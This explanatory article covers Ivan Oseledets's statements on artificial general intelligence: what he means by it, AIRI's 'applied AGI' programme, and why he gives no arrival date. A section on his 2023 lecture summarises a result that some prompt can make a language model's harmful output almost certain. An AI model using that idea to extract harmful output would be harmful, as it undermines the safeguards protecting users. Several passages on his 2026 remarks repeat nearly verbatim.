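# Ivan Oseledets on whether and when artificial general intelligence might arrive

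## Who Oseledets is and what he means by AGI

Ivan Oseledets, born in Moscow in 1983, is a Russian mathematician who runs the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI) in Moscow and is dean of the artificial intelligence faculty at Moscow State University. Since 2022 he has commented, mostly in Russian, on whether and when anyone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. But researchers and companies define it differently, and much of the difficulty in interpreting Oseledets's comments is working out what he means by it.

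### From tensor trains to AIRI

He made his reputation in numerical mathematics. His best-known idea, the tensor train, is a way of storing a huge table of numbers as a chain of small tables, which a computer multiplies together when it needs a particular entry. A table with ten indices of ten values each has ten billion entries, but if the tables in the chain can stay small, a few thousand numbers are enough to represent it. In February 2019 Vladimir Putin presented him with a state prize for young scientists for this work.

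He joined Skoltech, a graduate university in Moscow, as an associate professor in 2013, became a full professor in 2019 and took over its AI centre in 2021, according to ICQT-2025's *Ivan Oseledets*, a conference biography. AIRI's *Годовой отчёт* (annual report) for 2022 lists him as the head of one research group, Computational Intelligence, and Maxim Eremenko as chief executive. Oseledets became chief executive in 2023 and now leads a team that Startup Village's *Ivan Oseledets*, another event biography, puts at more than 200 scientists.

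Oseledets's newest post is dean of Moscow State University's AI faculty. The university's rector announced the faculty in September 2025, as reported in ForkLog's *Moscow State University Establishes AI Faculty*, and the university launched it on 21 April 2026 with Oseledets at its head, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin’s Daughter Takes Control of Closed AI Hub* (2026). It has places for 36 undergraduates and 36 master's students in the first year. A foundation of the aluminium billionaire Oleg Deripaska partly funds the faculty, as the Russian outlet T-invariant found in *“Sovereign” AI on Chinese Chips* (2026), and the state-owned bank VTB also backs it. T-invariant and The Moscow Times both place the faculty within a group of AI bodies at the university under Katerina Tikhonova, whom The Moscow Times describes as an alleged daughter of President Putin.

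It is less clear who backs AIRI. OpenSanctions, a database of company registers and sanctions lists, describes it as an autonomous non-profit organisation, a Russian legal form, but the US Treasury's sanctions list classes it as a state-owned enterprise. The Russian company register dates it to 24 December 2020. OpenSanctions reproduces both the register and Treasury entries, and neither names a founder or a main funder.

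AIRI works closely with Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The Finance Ministry owns half of Sberbank, according to Gateway House, an Indian think tank. AIRI built one of its main models of 2023 on Sberbank's language model GigaChat, and its headline result of 2024 went into the app of a Sberbank health company. Sberbank also became a founding member of Skoltech in December 2019 (Skoltech, 2019). These ties are consistent with Sberbank paying for much of AIRI's research, but they don't prove that the bank founded the institute or funds it.

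The Russian state also funds work on strong AI. Skoltech (2025) reported that its AI centre had won a place in a federal programme that gives each winner about 301 million roubles in 2025 and 375 million in 2026. The programme's priorities include "elements of strong AI" and multi-agent systems. The award went to Skoltech, not AIRI, but Oseledets teaches at Skoltech and heads AIRI, which has strong AI as a scientific aim. He therefore has reasons to present AGI as attainable that have nothing to do with the evidence. He may still be right, but his doubts about AGI probably deserve a little more weight than his optimism, since they run against his interest.

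### "Strong AI" and AGI

The usual Russian expression for AGI is *сильный ИИ*, literally "strong AI", which can mislead readers who know the phrase from philosophy. The American philosopher John Searle introduced it in 1980 for the thesis, which he rejected, that a computer running the right program would literally have a mind. Such a computer would understand a story, for example, and not merely give the answers of someone who understood it. AGI concerns what a machine can do. Even if a machine outperformed people at every intellectual task, whether it had a mind would still be an open question.

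Readers can check what AIRI means by "strong AI" in Russian by comparing its Russian and English texts. The opening letter of the 2023 English report says "systems of AGI" where the Russian report, *Годовой отчёт*, says *систем сильного AI*, "systems of strong AI". A laboratory whose Russian name means "Strong AI in Medicine" is called the "AGI Med" lab in English. The letter, which Oseledets signed, does not discuss consciousness or machine minds.

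Some Russian researchers require less of strong AI than human-level generality. ITMO, a university in St Petersburg, quotes a speaker at one of its AI meetings who expects strong AI systems "including professional ones". These would cover many tasks within an industry, keep themselves up to date through self-learning, and produce solutions faster than a strong expert with every digital tool available. This standard is demanding on speed but modest on breadth, since a system could meet it in urban planning without being useful for anything else.

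### What Oseledets has written about AGI

Oseledets's own definitions are disappointingly brief. In *Математика и ИИ* ("Mathematics and AI"), the slides for a 2023 lecture in Maikop, in southern Russia, he starts from the computer scientist John McCarthy's description of AI as the technology of making intelligent computing machines, and adds that one should distinguish AI from AGI. On the next slide he defines AI as any technology that uses machines to imitate human intelligence, including logic and sets of rules. Machine learning is the part of AI that uses statistical techniques, and deep learning is the part of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers.

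He gives no such definition of AGI. He spells out the abbreviation, says that it is something else, and then explains how to train a model: take examples with known answers, choose a family of functions with adjustable parameters, and adjust the parameters until the total error is as small as possible. The term does not appear in the remaining slides, which deal with approximation, geometry and language models. He may well have said more aloud. The slides do show that he doesn't use AGI as a grander name for existing AI. His "AI" is so broad that it includes a hand-written list of rules, and AGI has to be something beyond that.

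He is much bolder in the letter he signed in AIRI's *Annual report* for 2023. He writes that the main objective for the coming years is to develop "multimodal, multi-agent systems of AGI". Multimodal systems handle images, sound or video as well as text, and in multi-agent systems several AI agents divide a task and pass results to one another. He lists other Russian centres that work on AI and says that only AIRI has strong AI as its primary goal. He gives no date for reaching it, but writes "I believe we can achieve it". He argues that the technology has reached the necessary level and that AIRI has the strongest teams in the country.

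AIRI had this goal before Oseledets led it. Eremenko ended the letter in the 2022 report by wishing the institute breakthroughs on the way to strong AI. In his signed letter in the 2023 report, Oseledets calls AGI the primary goal and says AIRI can reach it. The same report's unsigned mission page gives the main goal as finding ways to use AI on complex scientific, social and economic problems, which suggests a centre for applied research.

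Right after stating the objective, Oseledets mentions Kandinsky, which makes images from text, its video version, and OmniFusion, which can hold a conversation about a picture. In AIRI's own comparison across ten benchmarks, OmniFusion matched or beat the open model LLaVA, although its language model had 7 billion parameters and LLaVA's had 13 billion. This is progress on the multimodal part of the objective, but it does little to advance the general part.

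### Applied AGI

A year later the term had become "applied AGI". In his letter in AIRI's *Annual report* for 2024, Oseledets writes that the institute had focused on this concept, which rested on scientific validity and benefit to business. He doesn't explain it further there. The details come from a diagram later in the report, headed "Towards applied AGI". The diagram's text is the institute's, so the wording may not be his, though as chief executive he presumably approved it.

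The diagram divides applied AGI into five areas. AIRI gives only keywords for each, which in their ordinary sense amount to this:

- Compute and data: training and running models efficiently, storing data well, and generating synthetic data, meaning artificial examples to train on.
- Multimodality: combining text, images, sound and other kinds of signal, ideally all of them in one system.
- Agency: pursuing a goal with little supervision, which takes planning, reasoning, learning on one's own and working with other agents.
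- Embodiment: the hardware, software and interfaces through which an AI acts in the physical world, as a robot does.
- World model: an internal picture of how the world works, good enough to forecast what will happen and to tell causes from effects.

There is also a sort of equation, in which AGI equals an engineering approach plus business benefit. It comes with four working requirements. The research should lead to publications at top conferences and in top journals. The ideas should go into a product or be tested in a business. The study should have a customer, and the customer should have analysed the likely business effect beforehand.

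The list of areas suggests a step towards human-level generality rather than a smaller aim under the same word. Someone who began with a general intelligence and worked backwards to its parts would write a similar list, while a company that only wanted software to read X-rays would have no use for embodiment and little for goal-setting. Two of the items, multimodality and multi-agent work, carry over from the 2023 objective. Some of the research also fits. AIRI built IGOR, a system in which a language model turns instructions into a plan and a second agent, trained by trial and error, carries out the plan in a virtual world. Oseledets ends his letter by thanking staff and partners because together they are "bringing AGI closer". In the Russian version, AIRI's *Годовой отчёт* for 2024, the phrase is that they are bringing the *appearance* of AGI closer, so he is talking about something that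 does not exist yet.

The four requirements fit the smaller aim better. None of them concerns how many kinds of task a system can do or how it compares with a person. A program that schedules lorries could meet all four. The Russian diagram is more explicit about the commercial side than the English one, because it mentions a benefit to "current business".

AIRI's main result for the year is similar. It is a pair of medical systems from the AGI Med lab, which sound useful but are narrow. One is an assistant in Sberbank's health app that makes a preliminary diagnosis, refers the patient to the right kind of specialist and explains test results. The other, Moonshot, drafts the findings and conclusion of a chest X-ray report and outlines the abnormalities. Its first version took second place in an international contest on writing radiology reports. The area labels don't mean much either, since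 AIRI files a method for transferring hairstyles between photographs under "Multimodality, Agency".

On balance, the smaller aim better explains what AIRI did in 2024 and how it judged success, but it doesn't explain the end of the letter, where plain "AGI" is still in the future. The most likely explanation is that Oseledets uses the two terms for two things. Applied AGI would then be a programme of useful systems, built from parts that a general intelligence would also need, and AGI would be the distant goal that the programme is meant to serve. He offers no argument in the letter that a hospital assistant and an X-ray model bring that goal closer.

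Whether AGI is near or far depends on which meaning of AGI is intended. If a system counts once it has a paper, a customer and a measurable benefit, then the system that explained blood tests on people's phones in 2024 was already AGI of a sort. A sceptic could accept that and still think human-level generality is decades away, because the two sides would disagree only about the word. Similarly, if Oseledets calls AGI distant, it doesn't follow that he expects little from AI in the next few years, since his own institute has a programme for getting value out of it now.

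Whether AGI requires a robot body makes the largest difference. If it does, software that outdid people at every desk job would still fall short, and the date would depend on motors and sensors as well as on models. The same software would qualify if AGI covers only intellectual tasks. The diagram includes embodiment among the areas of *applied* AGI, but neither the slides nor the two letters make clear whether Oseledets thinks the full version requires it.

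## Whether language models lead to AGI and what he says is missing

Oseledets doesn't appear to have said publicly whether larger language models would be enough for AGI. Together, his lectures, his 2026 interviews and a foresight report he worked on suggest that he sees language models as one of several parts AGI would need. This is an inference from indirect evidence.

### Language models in his lectures

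In the slides for his 2023 lecture in Maikop, Oseledets describes a large language model as a model of probability. From a huge amount of text, it learns how likely any sequence of tokens is, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of the whole sequence is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on:

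p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

To write, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats.

The formula does not settle how much such a model could learn to do. A model that can do arithmetic is better able to continue a worked solution, but having seen the same solution before may be enough. Oseledets raises this doubt about school mathematics, writing that current models had more or less learned to solve it, but that it was unclear whether they had "learned" or memorised. This matters for AGI because a system that only memorised would fail on problems that nobody had written up.

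He is also struck by an effect called self-instruct, in which a model given a few examples produces new ones that were not in its training data. He thinks language models need an "axiomatics", a set of basic principles that would explain such properties, so he presumably doesn't think he already knows where the models' limits lie.

The slides are fairly encouraging about model size. Experiments with modern networks show that, beyond a certain point, accuracy on new data improves again as researchers add adjustable parameters. Classical statistics predicts instead that a model with too many parameters will fit its training examples but do badly on new ones. Oseledets comments that having too many parameters seems not to be so bad, and often helps.

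But training may not get a large network to do everything it could in principle do. Oseledets gives the example of the curve y = x². Dmitry Yarotsky proved in 2017 that a simple kind of deep network can approximate it with an error that falls exponentially as the number of parameters grows. Oseledets notes that this never happens in practice, because the standard training methods don't find the right parameters. He draws a conclusion only about smooth functions, for which he wants more stable architectures, but the same gap could matter for AGI. Even if some setting of a huge model's parameters amounted to general intelligence, training might not find it.

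The slides also include a theoretical result about control. If a language model has any chance of producing a "bad" text, some opening prompt makes a bad text almost certain, and one can estimate how long that prompt has to be. As he states it, the result applies to models of any size. It limits how safely people can use a language model, but has little to do with how capable one could become.

His later lectures seem to have focused on methods, and none of the titles listed here mentions AGI. In October 2023 he gave a plenary talk on computation, AI and ChatGPT, *Вычислительные технологии решения многомерных задач, искусственный интеллект, нейросеть ChatGPT*. In February 2024 he spoke at Moscow's Steklov Mathematical Institute on *How maths can help in the development and research of artificial intelligence*. His entry in Math-Net.Ru, a database of Russian mathematicians, is titled *Oseledets,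 Ivan Valer'evich* and also lists a March 2025 talk on the methods of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and two talks on quantisation, which means storing a model's parameters less precisely to save memory.

### The "elements of AGI"

The closest thing to an answer is in *Горизонты искусственного интеллекта* ("Horizons of artificial intelligence"), a foresight report that the AI Alliance Network, an international group of AI associations, published in November 2025. More than 270 researchers from 36 countries contributed. The chapter "Elements of AGI" acknowledges Oseledets, Tian Ye of Anhui University and Sergey Kolyubin of ITMO for their work on it, and Oseledets is on the report's main editorial board. The chapter condenses interviews and group sessions with many experts, so one can't attribute any particular sentence to him, but he probably agrees with its main claims.

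One of those claims is that scaling up existing architectures has exposed their fundamental limits. The models hallucinate, meaning that they state false things with confidence, and they are weak at reflection, meaning that they check their own reasoning badly. They are also expensive. According to the chapter, these problems have renewed interest in other lines of research, and AGI is more likely to come from several lines converging than from a single leap. It names five:

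- Reasoning and reflection, including ways for a model to judge how sure it should be.
- Continual learning, in which a system goes on learning from experience without losing old skills.
- Hybrid AI, which joins neural networks to logic, databases and other tools.
- Embodied and multi-agent systems, which learn by acting and by working with one another.
- Models of the brain and mind, mainly as a long-term source of ideas about memory and energy use.

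The chapter treats language models, and models that handle both text and images, as the base layer for perception and planning in embodied and multi-agent systems. If Oseledets agrees, he would say that larger language models are useful for AGI but not sufficient.

"Fundamental" is a strong word here, because the chapter contains no measurements of how hallucination or self-checking changes with model size, and further training of the same architectures might reduce both problems. The report's opening chapter, which credits other researchers, is more optimistic about scaling. It cites research on how performance grows with size as showing that, at a certain level, language models surpass people at many cognitive tasks, including creativity.

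### Small models and teams of agents

Oseledets told Ilya Sklyuev in an interview that huge models are often unnecessary and that researchers should develop small models and multi-agent systems. He added that models of any given size were gradually improving. The interview, *Наука должна оставаться международной* ("Science must remain international"), appeared in the partner section of the business daily Vedomosti in October 2026.

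He was answering a question about how to make up for limited access to computing power, so this is advice for researchers who are short of chips. It would make sense even if huge models were the surest way to AGI. He did mention strong AI earlier in the interview, when he linked Russia's prospects to its school of mathematics and physics. He says that school is turning to building models, including strong AI, and to finding clever ways to do advanced work with fewer resources. He is not a neutral judge of the results. When Sklyuev asked in which areas Russian researchers could compete with the leading laboratories, he said all of them.

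Oseledets gives a medical example of a multi-agent system. AIRI organised consultations between pairs of doctors, one of whom played a patient with a particular diagnosis. It collected about 2,000 chains of reasoning and used them to build a system with six stages and 16 agents, which was working in Sberbank's health service in 2025. The role-play was necessary because archived case notes may record what a doctor decided but not how. Oseledets argues that, for industrial uses, developers have to understand how a specialist takes account of constraints, makes mistakes and corrects them. He gives no figure for the system's accuracy.

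Oseledets's example of small models is OCC-RAG, a family of language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters that answer questions about a text the user supplies. Small models suit this job because the text provides the facts, so the model doesn't have to store them. OCC-RAG can combine several facts, and it can decline to answer when the text doesn't contain enough information. Oseledets says that it matches models two to six times its size on such tasks. Those models are also small by today's standards, since six times 1.7 billion is only about 10 billion. On ConFiQA, a test of whether answers stick to the supplied text, OCC-RAG beat Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Oseledets notes that the comparison with larger models holds for certain tasks and specific tests.

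The most impressive results come from CADENA, which turns a scan of a machine part into a computer model that an engineer can edit. It carries out one operation at a time, comparing the result with the part's shape before choosing the next. On the BenchCAD test, it scored 91% for recovering the part's volume, against 71% for leading foreign models and 75% for specialised ones.

These systems fit the foresight chapter fairly well. OCC-RAG's refusals help prevent hallucination, CADENA checks its own work as it goes, and the medical system divides a problem among agents. A general intelligence would probably need to do all of this. But AGI also has to handle tasks its builders did not prepare it for, and no score on a single kind of task can measure that ability. To adapt the medical system to tax law, engineers, rather than the system itself, would have to find tax lawyers, record their reasoning,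 and design new stages and agents.

A multi-agent system would come much closer to AGI if it could do this work itself. Elsewhere in the foresight report, contributors propose "master systems" that would create specialised agents as needed and manage them. Giving such a system a series of unfamiliar jobs would test the multi-agent route to AGI better than anything Oseledets cites.

A method that lets a small model match one six times larger will often improve large models as well, so whoever has the most computing power can benefit from both efficiency and size. Pursuing efficiency, as Oseledets recommends, may keep Russian laboratories competitive, but that doesn't show that something other than scale determines which laboratories lead.

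He also praised MIKASA-Robo, a set of tests for different kinds of memory in robots. He listed it among Russian work he considers important, along with a model for controlling robots and an automatic weather forecaster, but he did not say that memory is what is missing for AGI.

### Kalyaev's advice

Igor Kalyaev, a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, would go further toward small, practical systems. According to www1.ru's *Russia should focus on applied AI models*, he said in June 2025 that trying to create universal language models that can solve any problem is a dead end. He argues that such models may be very knowledgeable but less effective in specific areas, that Russia lacks the money to build the largest ones, and that the investment might not pay off. He would still develop language models, but for particular jobs with a clear practical benefit.

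Kalyaev and Oseledets could easily agree about OCC-RAG, CADENA and much of applied AGI. They differ over whether Russia should aim for universal systems. AIRI describes its mission as creating "universal artificial intelligence systems that solve real-world problems". Oseledets told Vedomosti that Russia needs its own technology for building models because it could lose access to foreign ones and because people who can't build models can't develop them further.

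Kalyaev's case is mostly about money, so it could be right for Russia even if a richer laboratory reached AGI with language models next year. His technical argument, that a model loses depth as it gains breadth, is easier to check, and the BenchCAD figures give it mixed support. CADENA beat the leading foreign models by 20 points, but the other specialised models beat them by only four. If those foreign models are general-purpose, as the comparison implies, they nearly matched most of the specialised ones.

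### What he leaves to people

Oseledets is more specific about research, where he says people are still needed, at least to put forward hypotheses, find patterns and understand results. AIRI, Innopolis University and ITMO have built a system of research agents that can study the literature, run experiments on cloud servers and write a paper in the required format once someone gives it a task. Oseledets told Vedomosti that research groups could use AI to do work that once took a whole institute, but that scientists are not going away.

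He had made similar remarks three weeks earlier at a youth festival in Yekaterinburg. According to Tatar-inform's *Ученый Оселедец назвал главные навыки человека в эпоху искусственного интеллекта* (2026), he considers common sense, setting tasks and asking the right questions increasingly valuable because AI is good at going through options but has difficulty when it has no starting ideas. He also thinks it is important for people to find analogies and see what works quickly.

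Oseledets also expects AI to help scientists find analogies and come up with ideas faster, as Anastasia Balabanova reported from the same festival in *Самолеты и лекарства быстрее* (2026). So he seems to mean that AI can contribute to a hypothesis, but a person still has to provide the starting point and judge the result.

In Tatar-inform's account, Oseledets says that beginners can start with practice, because they can now get results from AI in ordinary language, but that developing new approaches and models takes more fundamental knowledge. Nakanune.ru's headline from the festival, *Есть ИИ: декан МГУ объявил знания неважными* (2026), in which the dean declares knowledge unimportant, is therefore wrong as a summary of his view. He may have said something careless about memorising facts, but the article's summary attributes the claim to him without quoting him.

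His emphasis on questions is common among Russian academics. The heads of leading universities, meeting in St Petersburg in December 2026, also concluded that formulating the right questions was becoming more important for discovery than finding answers, according to Kommersant's *Участники Конгресса молодых ученых обсудили подготовку исследователей в эпоху ИИ*. Their agreement is weak evidence, since they have an obvious interest in teaching still being needed.

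The foresight report has some material on both sides of his claim about hypotheses. In the opening chapter, the contributors write that AI for science began systematically generating new knowledge in 2024 and 2025. They also describe researchers using language models to propose and assess new neural network designs, which looks a lot like having starting ideas.

The chapter on generative models points to methods like AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that combines language models with an evolutionary algorithm. The models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the next round starts from the best versions. The search can run without people, but they still have to choose the problem and supply the test, which is close to the division of labour that Oseledets describes.

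In the same chapter, the contributors also write that models generalise weakly and do badly in conditions absent from their training. That supports his view, because it would make it harder for models to form hypotheses about anything new. But all of this is expert opinion from 2025, and the contributors note that knowledge about AI goes out of date quickly, so it can't show what the systems of late 2026 can do.

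AlphaEvolve depends on a computer being able to score every attempt, and there is no comparable way to score whether a question is worth years of a research group's time. AI may therefore do best in fields where errors can be detected quickly, and worse where success depends on judgement. If so, his claim will probably fail first in parts of mathematics, his own subject, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line.

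He doesn't say whether these limits are permanent. In 2023 he wrote that AIRI could achieve strong AI. If he meant a system that matches people across intellectual work, that system would have to form hypotheses too, so he can't consistently think that only people ever will. If he meant something closer to applied AGI, there is no conflict, because useful systems could leave the hypotheses to scientists indefinitely. His remarks are more naturally read as being about current systems, since he was talking about how research groups will work and what students should learn now. He has not offered a reason to think that no future system could form hypotheses, which he would need to argue that the limits are permanent.

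The state news agency RIA Novosti (2026), in *ИИ можно использовать с десяти лет* ("AI can be used from the age of ten"), asked him when children should start using AI. He suggested about ten, when he thinks some awareness and analytical thinking begin to form. He added that AI develops children's imagination in a certain way, and proposed that teachers work out how to use it for their benefit. The subject is new, but he doesn't mention AGI.

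In September he spoke at the youth festival in Yekaterinburg. In *На Международном фестивале молодежи в Екатеринбурге обсудили возможности ИИ*, a report for the state broadcaster's site Vesti, Yakovleva (2026) quotes him as saying that the number of AI researchers in Russia has probably grown about tenfold since 2021. He credits a support programme for AI centres that the Economic Development Ministry helped set up that year. He also made his remarks about common sense and good questions there, and told the news agency TASS that AI would let research groups do the work of a whole institute, as Balabanova reported. That prediction has no date and doesn't require AGI.

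Much of Oseledets's October interview with Vedomosti repeats what he said in September, including his points about tenfold growth and small groups producing as much as an institute. He adds a comparison of Russia with China and the United States, and returns to the subject of strong AI.

When interviewer Ilya Sklyuev asks what Russia should aim for in the global AI race, Oseledets answers that Russia must have its own technology for building models, and that its school of mathematics and physics is turning to this work, including strong AI. He adds that the country's potential allows it to set very ambitious research goals. He doesn't say whether he expects strong AI soon or expects a long race in which Russia should start early.

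The answer does differ from the 2023 letter in one way. In the letter, he wrote that AIRI was the only Russian centre with strong AI as its primary goal, and that he believed AIRI could achieve it. In this answer, he attributes the goal to Russian science in general and makes no promise of success. Other Russian centres may have taken up the goal since the letter, or he may have spoken for the country because the question was about the country. The interview's cooler tone is weak evidence that he has lost confidence, because a letter that opens an annual report is meant to encourage staff and partners.

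His statements therefore don't show that he came to see AGI as nearer or further away. TV BRICS apparently didn't raise the subject, but he later described AGI as the goal of his institute, and then as one of the goals of Russian science.

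## When AGI might arrive, and how his statements have changed since 2022

Oseledets doesn't appear to have said when he expects AGI. His signed letters, 2023 lecture slides and 2026 interviews seem to contain no year, range of years or probability for it. He may still have offered a guess somewhere less formal. AIRI's 2024 annual report lists three podcasts with him from that year alone and links to his Telegram channel.

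Oseledets came closest to giving a time frame in 2023, when he called AGI systems the main objective "for the upcoming years" in his letter in AIRI's *Results 2023*, the English edition of the institute's annual report. This describes what the institute will work on, and it could work on AGI for many years without achieving it.

### From 2022 to 2025

The baseline is an interview of 1 June 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when Oseledets was director of Skoltech's AI centre. In *Artificial Intelligence Around Us*, Kukava (2022) asked him for the broadcaster TV BRICS what AI is, where people already use it, and whether it will be able to force people out of their professions. The broadcaster's summary lists no question about AGI and doesn't give his answers, so it doesn't show what he believed about AGI at the time.

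Oseledets's first recorded mentions of AGI are from 2023, in the Maikop slides and the AIRI letter. By then ChatGPT had come out, and he had taken over an institute that already had strong AI as its goal. The new job probably explains why he wrote about AGI in the letter, since his predecessor had ended the previous year's letter with it. ChatGPT may explain some of his optimism, because he argues that the technology has reached the necessary level.

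In his 2024 letter, Oseledets introduces applied AGI and expresses a milder hope than the year before, that AIRI is bringing AGI closer. Any progress would do that, whether two years of work remained or fifty, so this hope gives no timeline. He also writes, even more vaguely, that connecting researchers from different places and fields will bring "unpredictable, but pleasant results".

In 2025 the foresight report he helped to edit came much closer to giving dates. Charts in an appendix, which run from 2025 to 2035 and beyond, give two years for each research task. The first is when the experts expect a breakthrough that brings a solution much nearer. The second is when they expect the task to be exhausted, meaning that it counts as solved and they foresee no more discoveries. The tasks under "Elements of AGI" include AI for autonomous robots, models of the nervous system, and mechanisms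 for remembering and forgetting.

The latest of these years is not the experts' date for AGI. It would be a lower limit if AGI needed every item on the list, but the contributors don't claim that it does, and they treat brain modelling mainly as a long-term source of ideas. Someone would also have to combine the parts into one system, which could take any length of time. The years come from group sessions with many experts, so even a date derived from them would not be Oseledets's own forecast.

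The contributors also give two reasons to distrust any single date. In the AGI chapter, they write that the definition of AGI is not settled enough to mark out the field clearly. The chapter on society, which credits other researchers, refers to the "gradual appearance" of AGI. If AGI does appear gradually, two people who watched the same systems arrive could disagree by years about when AGI began.

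### What he said in 2026

By June 2026 Oseledets was also a dean, and journalists had started asking him about education. In *ИИ можно использовать с десяти лет* ("AI can be used from the age of ten"), the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) asked him when people can start using AI. He suggested about age ten, when he thinks some awareness and analytical thinking begin to form. He added that AI develops children's imagination in a certain way, and proposed that teachers work out how to use it for their benefit. He did not mention AGI.

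In September he spoke at the youth festival in Yekaterinburg. Yakovleva (2026), in *На Международном фестивале молодежи в Екатеринбурге обсудили возможности ИИ*, a report for the state news site Vesti, quotes him as saying that the number of AI researchers in Russia has probably grown about tenfold since 2021. He credits a support programme for AI centres, which began that year with the involvement of the Economic Development Ministry. He also told the news agency TASS, as Balabanova reported, that AI would let research groups do the work of a whole institute. This prediction has no date and doesn't require AGI.

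In the October interview in Vedomosti, Oseledets repeats the tenfold growth figure and the point about research groups. He adds a comparison of Russia with China and the United States, and returns to the subject of strong AI.

When Sklyuev asks what Russia should aim for in the global AI race, Oseledets names strong AI among the models that Russian science is turning to build. He adds that the country's potential allows it to set very ambitious research goals. He discusses strong AI only as a goal, and doesn't say whether he expects it soon or expects a long race that Russia should start early.

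In the 2023 letter, Oseledets wrote that AIRI was the only Russian centre with strong AI as its primary goal, and that he believed AIRI could achieve it. In his answer to Sklyuev, he attributes the goal to Russian science in general and doesn't promise success. Other Russian centres may have taken up the goal since then, or he may have spoken for the country simply because Sklyuev asked about it. The interview's cooler tone is weak evidence that he has lost confidence, because chief executives write the opening letter of an annual report partly to encourage staff and partners.

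Nothing in these statements suggests that he thinks AGI is nearer or further off than he did in 2023. The changes are mostly in his job and in who was asking him.

### Level with China by the end of 2027

His one dated forecast is about when Russia might catch up with China, not when AGI might arrive. According to the introduction to the Vedomosti interview, Oseledets thinks Russia is a few months behind in developing foundation models (the large general models on which developers build many applications) and may draw level by the end of 2027. In his answer to Sklyuev, he puts China about half a year behind the United States.

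Oseledets estimates that China trails American laboratories by about six months and that Russia trails China by a few months more. He forecasts that Russia may catch up with China by the end of 2027. This forecast doesn't include a date for AGI. Whether Americans built it in 2028 or 2060, Russia and China might both follow about six months later.

If Russia caught up with China and China's gap with the United States stayed the same, Russia would still be half a year behind the United States. Russia could also catch up because Chinese progress slowed, in which case Russia might match China even as AGI became more distant.

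Oseledets's optimism about Russia reaching parity with China doesn't imply that he expects no rapid self-improvement in AI by 2027. Even if he expected such a jump to put the leading laboratory far ahead of everyone else, that laboratory could be American, and Russia could still catch up with China, which is also behind.

Unlike anything he has said about AGI, the parity forecast is fairly easy to check. At the end of 2027, someone could run the best Russian model on a set of tests and look up when a Chinese model first got the same scores. He would be right if that had happened the same month, but if it had happened the previous winter, Russia would still be behind. Even then, the forecast would not strictly be wrong, because he said only that Russia "may" draw level.

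It is harder to judge how likely he is to be right, because he doesn't explain how he measured either gap, and Sklyuev moves on to sanctions without asking. He calls the tenfold growth in researchers a rough estimate and gives no starting number. If accurate, that growth of nearly 60% a year over five years would be a good reason for optimism, though more researchers don't make up for missing chips. The interview also ran in the newspaper's partner section, so its news desk may not have checked the figures.

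### People who do give dates

Others have been much less cautious, and their predictions differ by more than sixty years. In 2020 the Russian official Dmitry Peskov ruled out AGI for the next 70 years, or until 2090. In August 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he expected the company to have AGI internally by the end of the year.

The AI Futures Project's view is closer to Altman's. In its "AI 2027" scenario, published in April 2025, a leading company builds superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at practically every intellectual task, by the end of 2027. That is a higher standard than the usual definition of AGI, which only requires AI to do as well as people. Progress in the scenario is so fast because each generation of models speeds up the research that produces the next.

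Peskov spoke two years before ChatGPT, so new evidence presumably explains some of the disagreement. Russian officials now speak about AI differently too. In April 2026 Maxim Oreshkin, a senior Kremlin official, said that AI was approaching independent evolution. He gave no date either, and the phrase could mean anything from models that help train their successors to systems that develop without people. The foresight report's opening chapter makes the milder claim that systems able to improve themselves without constant human control could speed up progress.

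Oseledets's statements are compatible with nearly all of these views, except probably Peskov's. In 2023, Oseledets wrote that AIRI could achieve strong AI because the technology was ready and the institute had the right teams. That would be a strange argument to make if he didn't expect strong AI before 2090, when he would be over a hundred. Otherwise, his statements fit an arrival next year about as well as one in the 2050s.

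### Whether he should name a date

Oseledets has decent reasons not to predict a year for AGI's arrival. AGI has no agreed definition, and he has said that language models still lack a theory that would explain their properties.

Professional forecasters have also done badly at much easier questions about AI. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged for a group of them to predict how well AI would do on several tests. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compares their predictions with the results. For MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, they expected a best score of 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual best was 50.3%. If forecasters can miss by that much on one test in less than a year, a date for AGI from Oseledets might not be very reliable.

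But Steinhardt could only find this out because the forecasters had written down numbers. They had underestimated progress in mathematics, so they could correct for the error by expecting faster progress next time, and nobody can make a similar adjustment to a view without a number.

The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which takes the probability someone gave, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result, so lower is better. Someone who gives AGI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 will score about 0.12 if it does and 0.42 if it doesn't. A scenario like "AI 2027" has no single probability to score, but from the start of 2028 anyone will be able to compare it with what happened. AGI could disprove Peskov's claim any day, but nobody can confirm it until 2090. Oseledets can't be given a Brier score because he hasn't stated a probability.

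His silence about when AGI might arrive also has a practical downside. Undergraduates who enter his new faculty now will probably graduate around 2030. If he thought AGI had an even chance of arriving by then, they should arguably learn different things than if he thought it was fifty years away. He is choosing what to teach them, so he must be acting on some rough idea of the future, even if he has never put it into numbers.

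There are therefore much better reasons to avoid naming a single year than to avoid giving any probability at all. He could start with a smaller milestone than AGI. He thinks people are still needed to put forward hypotheses, so he could estimate the probability that, by the end of 2028, AIRI's research agents will choose their own question and get the resulting paper into a top conference without human help. People could check that forecast without agreeing on what AGI means.
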